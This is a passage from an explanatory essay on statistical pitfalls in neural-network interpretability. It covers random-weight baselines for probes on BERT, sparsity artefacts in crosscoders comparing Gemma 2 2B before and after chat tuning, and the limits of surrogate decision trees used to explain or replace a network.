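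The paper also distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail: the analyst may have estimated it from too little data, even the best admissible explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. Refitting with larger query samples addresses the first. It doesn't help a depth-three tree fit a complicated network, and it doesn't make the feature at the root a measure of mechanism.

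In a large network, we don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate mechanisms, because backup pathways may operate only in some contexts. Forcing an activation to an unusual value can also switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. To compare two retrained networks, we must find the unit in one that corresponds to A in the other, and training doesn't label it. *Dead Salmons* cites work in which incompatible explanations of one network all scored well on interventions, so a good score for one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

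### Comparing with a random network

The paper's title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. An interpretability method can fail in the same way by finding an explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

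The proposed check is to run the whole method on versions of the network with random weights. The analyst measures how well the explanation fits each time and calculates a p-value as in the earlier permutation tests, using random networks instead of shuffles. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

*Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones well above chance at every layer, but when compared with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT, the result wasn't significant at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The test measures what training has added. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already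 present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random weights.

A reliable difference between surrogate trees is also not evidence that either network has learned a new mechanism. Two networks with random weights usually compute different functions, so with enough queries the trees fitted to them will differ reliably. Comparing trained networks with random ones can test whether a pattern comes from training, but to test whether a new procedure changed the pattern, the analyst still needs retrained networks, as in the protocol.

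### When the surrogate's training penalty creates the difference

Artefacts of the surrogate can mislead an analyst even when the analyst looks inside the networks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that represents two models at once. For each piece of text, it produces one shared list of features, but each feature has a separate direction for each model. Researchers had assumed that a feature exists in only one model if its direction has length zero in the other.

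Minder and colleagues compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. Using the standard crosscoder, they found 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most failed tests of whether they were specific to the chat model.

The cause was a penalty in the crosscoder's training that discourages it from using many features. The penalty for each feature is its activity multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the crosscoder can lower the penalty by shrinking the base direction to zero and leaving that part of the activations unexplained. It can also represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model, because the total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature.

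To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and calculate the strength at which it best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the same figure for the chat model. The ratio is near zero if the feature is specific to the chat model and near one if it is equally present in both. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, to tell the two artefacts apart. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, instead of penalising their size, largely avoided both artefacts.

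They then tested which features affected behaviour by adding selected chat features to the base model's activations, passing the result through the rest of the chat model, and measuring how far the predictions were from those of the real chat model. They ranked 3,176 features from the improved crosscoder by how chat-specific their directions appeared. Over nine tokens near the start of a response, adding the top half closed 50 percent of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed 6 percent. With the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which features mattered.

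The bias did not show up in overall performance. When Minder and colleagues added all the features, both crosscoders closed about 78 percent of the gap over those tokens. Refitting might not have exposed it either, because crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently showed similar effects. The bias is systematic, so low refit variance does not rule it out.

The improved method also has limits. Minder and colleagues can't tell whether a chat-specific feature is new or is an existing feature that now responds to different text. They tested mainly small models at a middle layer. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it reconstructed.

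### When the surrogate makes the decisions

All of this assumes that the analyst wants to learn about the network. *Approximation trees* points out that the situation is different if the tree replaces the network. If the hospital uses the tree to diagnose patients, the path a patient takes through it is a complete account of how the tree reached the diagnosis. Chance may have determined whether age or shape ended up at the top, but the tree still decides by testing whichever feature is there. If the hospital replaces the tree with another, the mechanism that makes the decisions has changed, even if both trees came from the same network.

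This is a good reply, but it applies only to the tree's own decisions. If the network still makes the diagnoses and the hospital uses a tree with 94 percent fidelity to explain them, for 6 patients in 100 the tree explains a diagnosis that the network didn't give. For the other 94, the network may have reached the same diagnosis in a different way.

Refit variance matters even when the hospital uses the tree itself to diagnose patients. Two trees can both imitate the network closely and still disagree about some patients, whose diagnoses may then depend on which query sample the software drew. Each tree would correctly show how it reached its diagnosis, but neither would contain a medical reason for the hospital to use it instead of the other.
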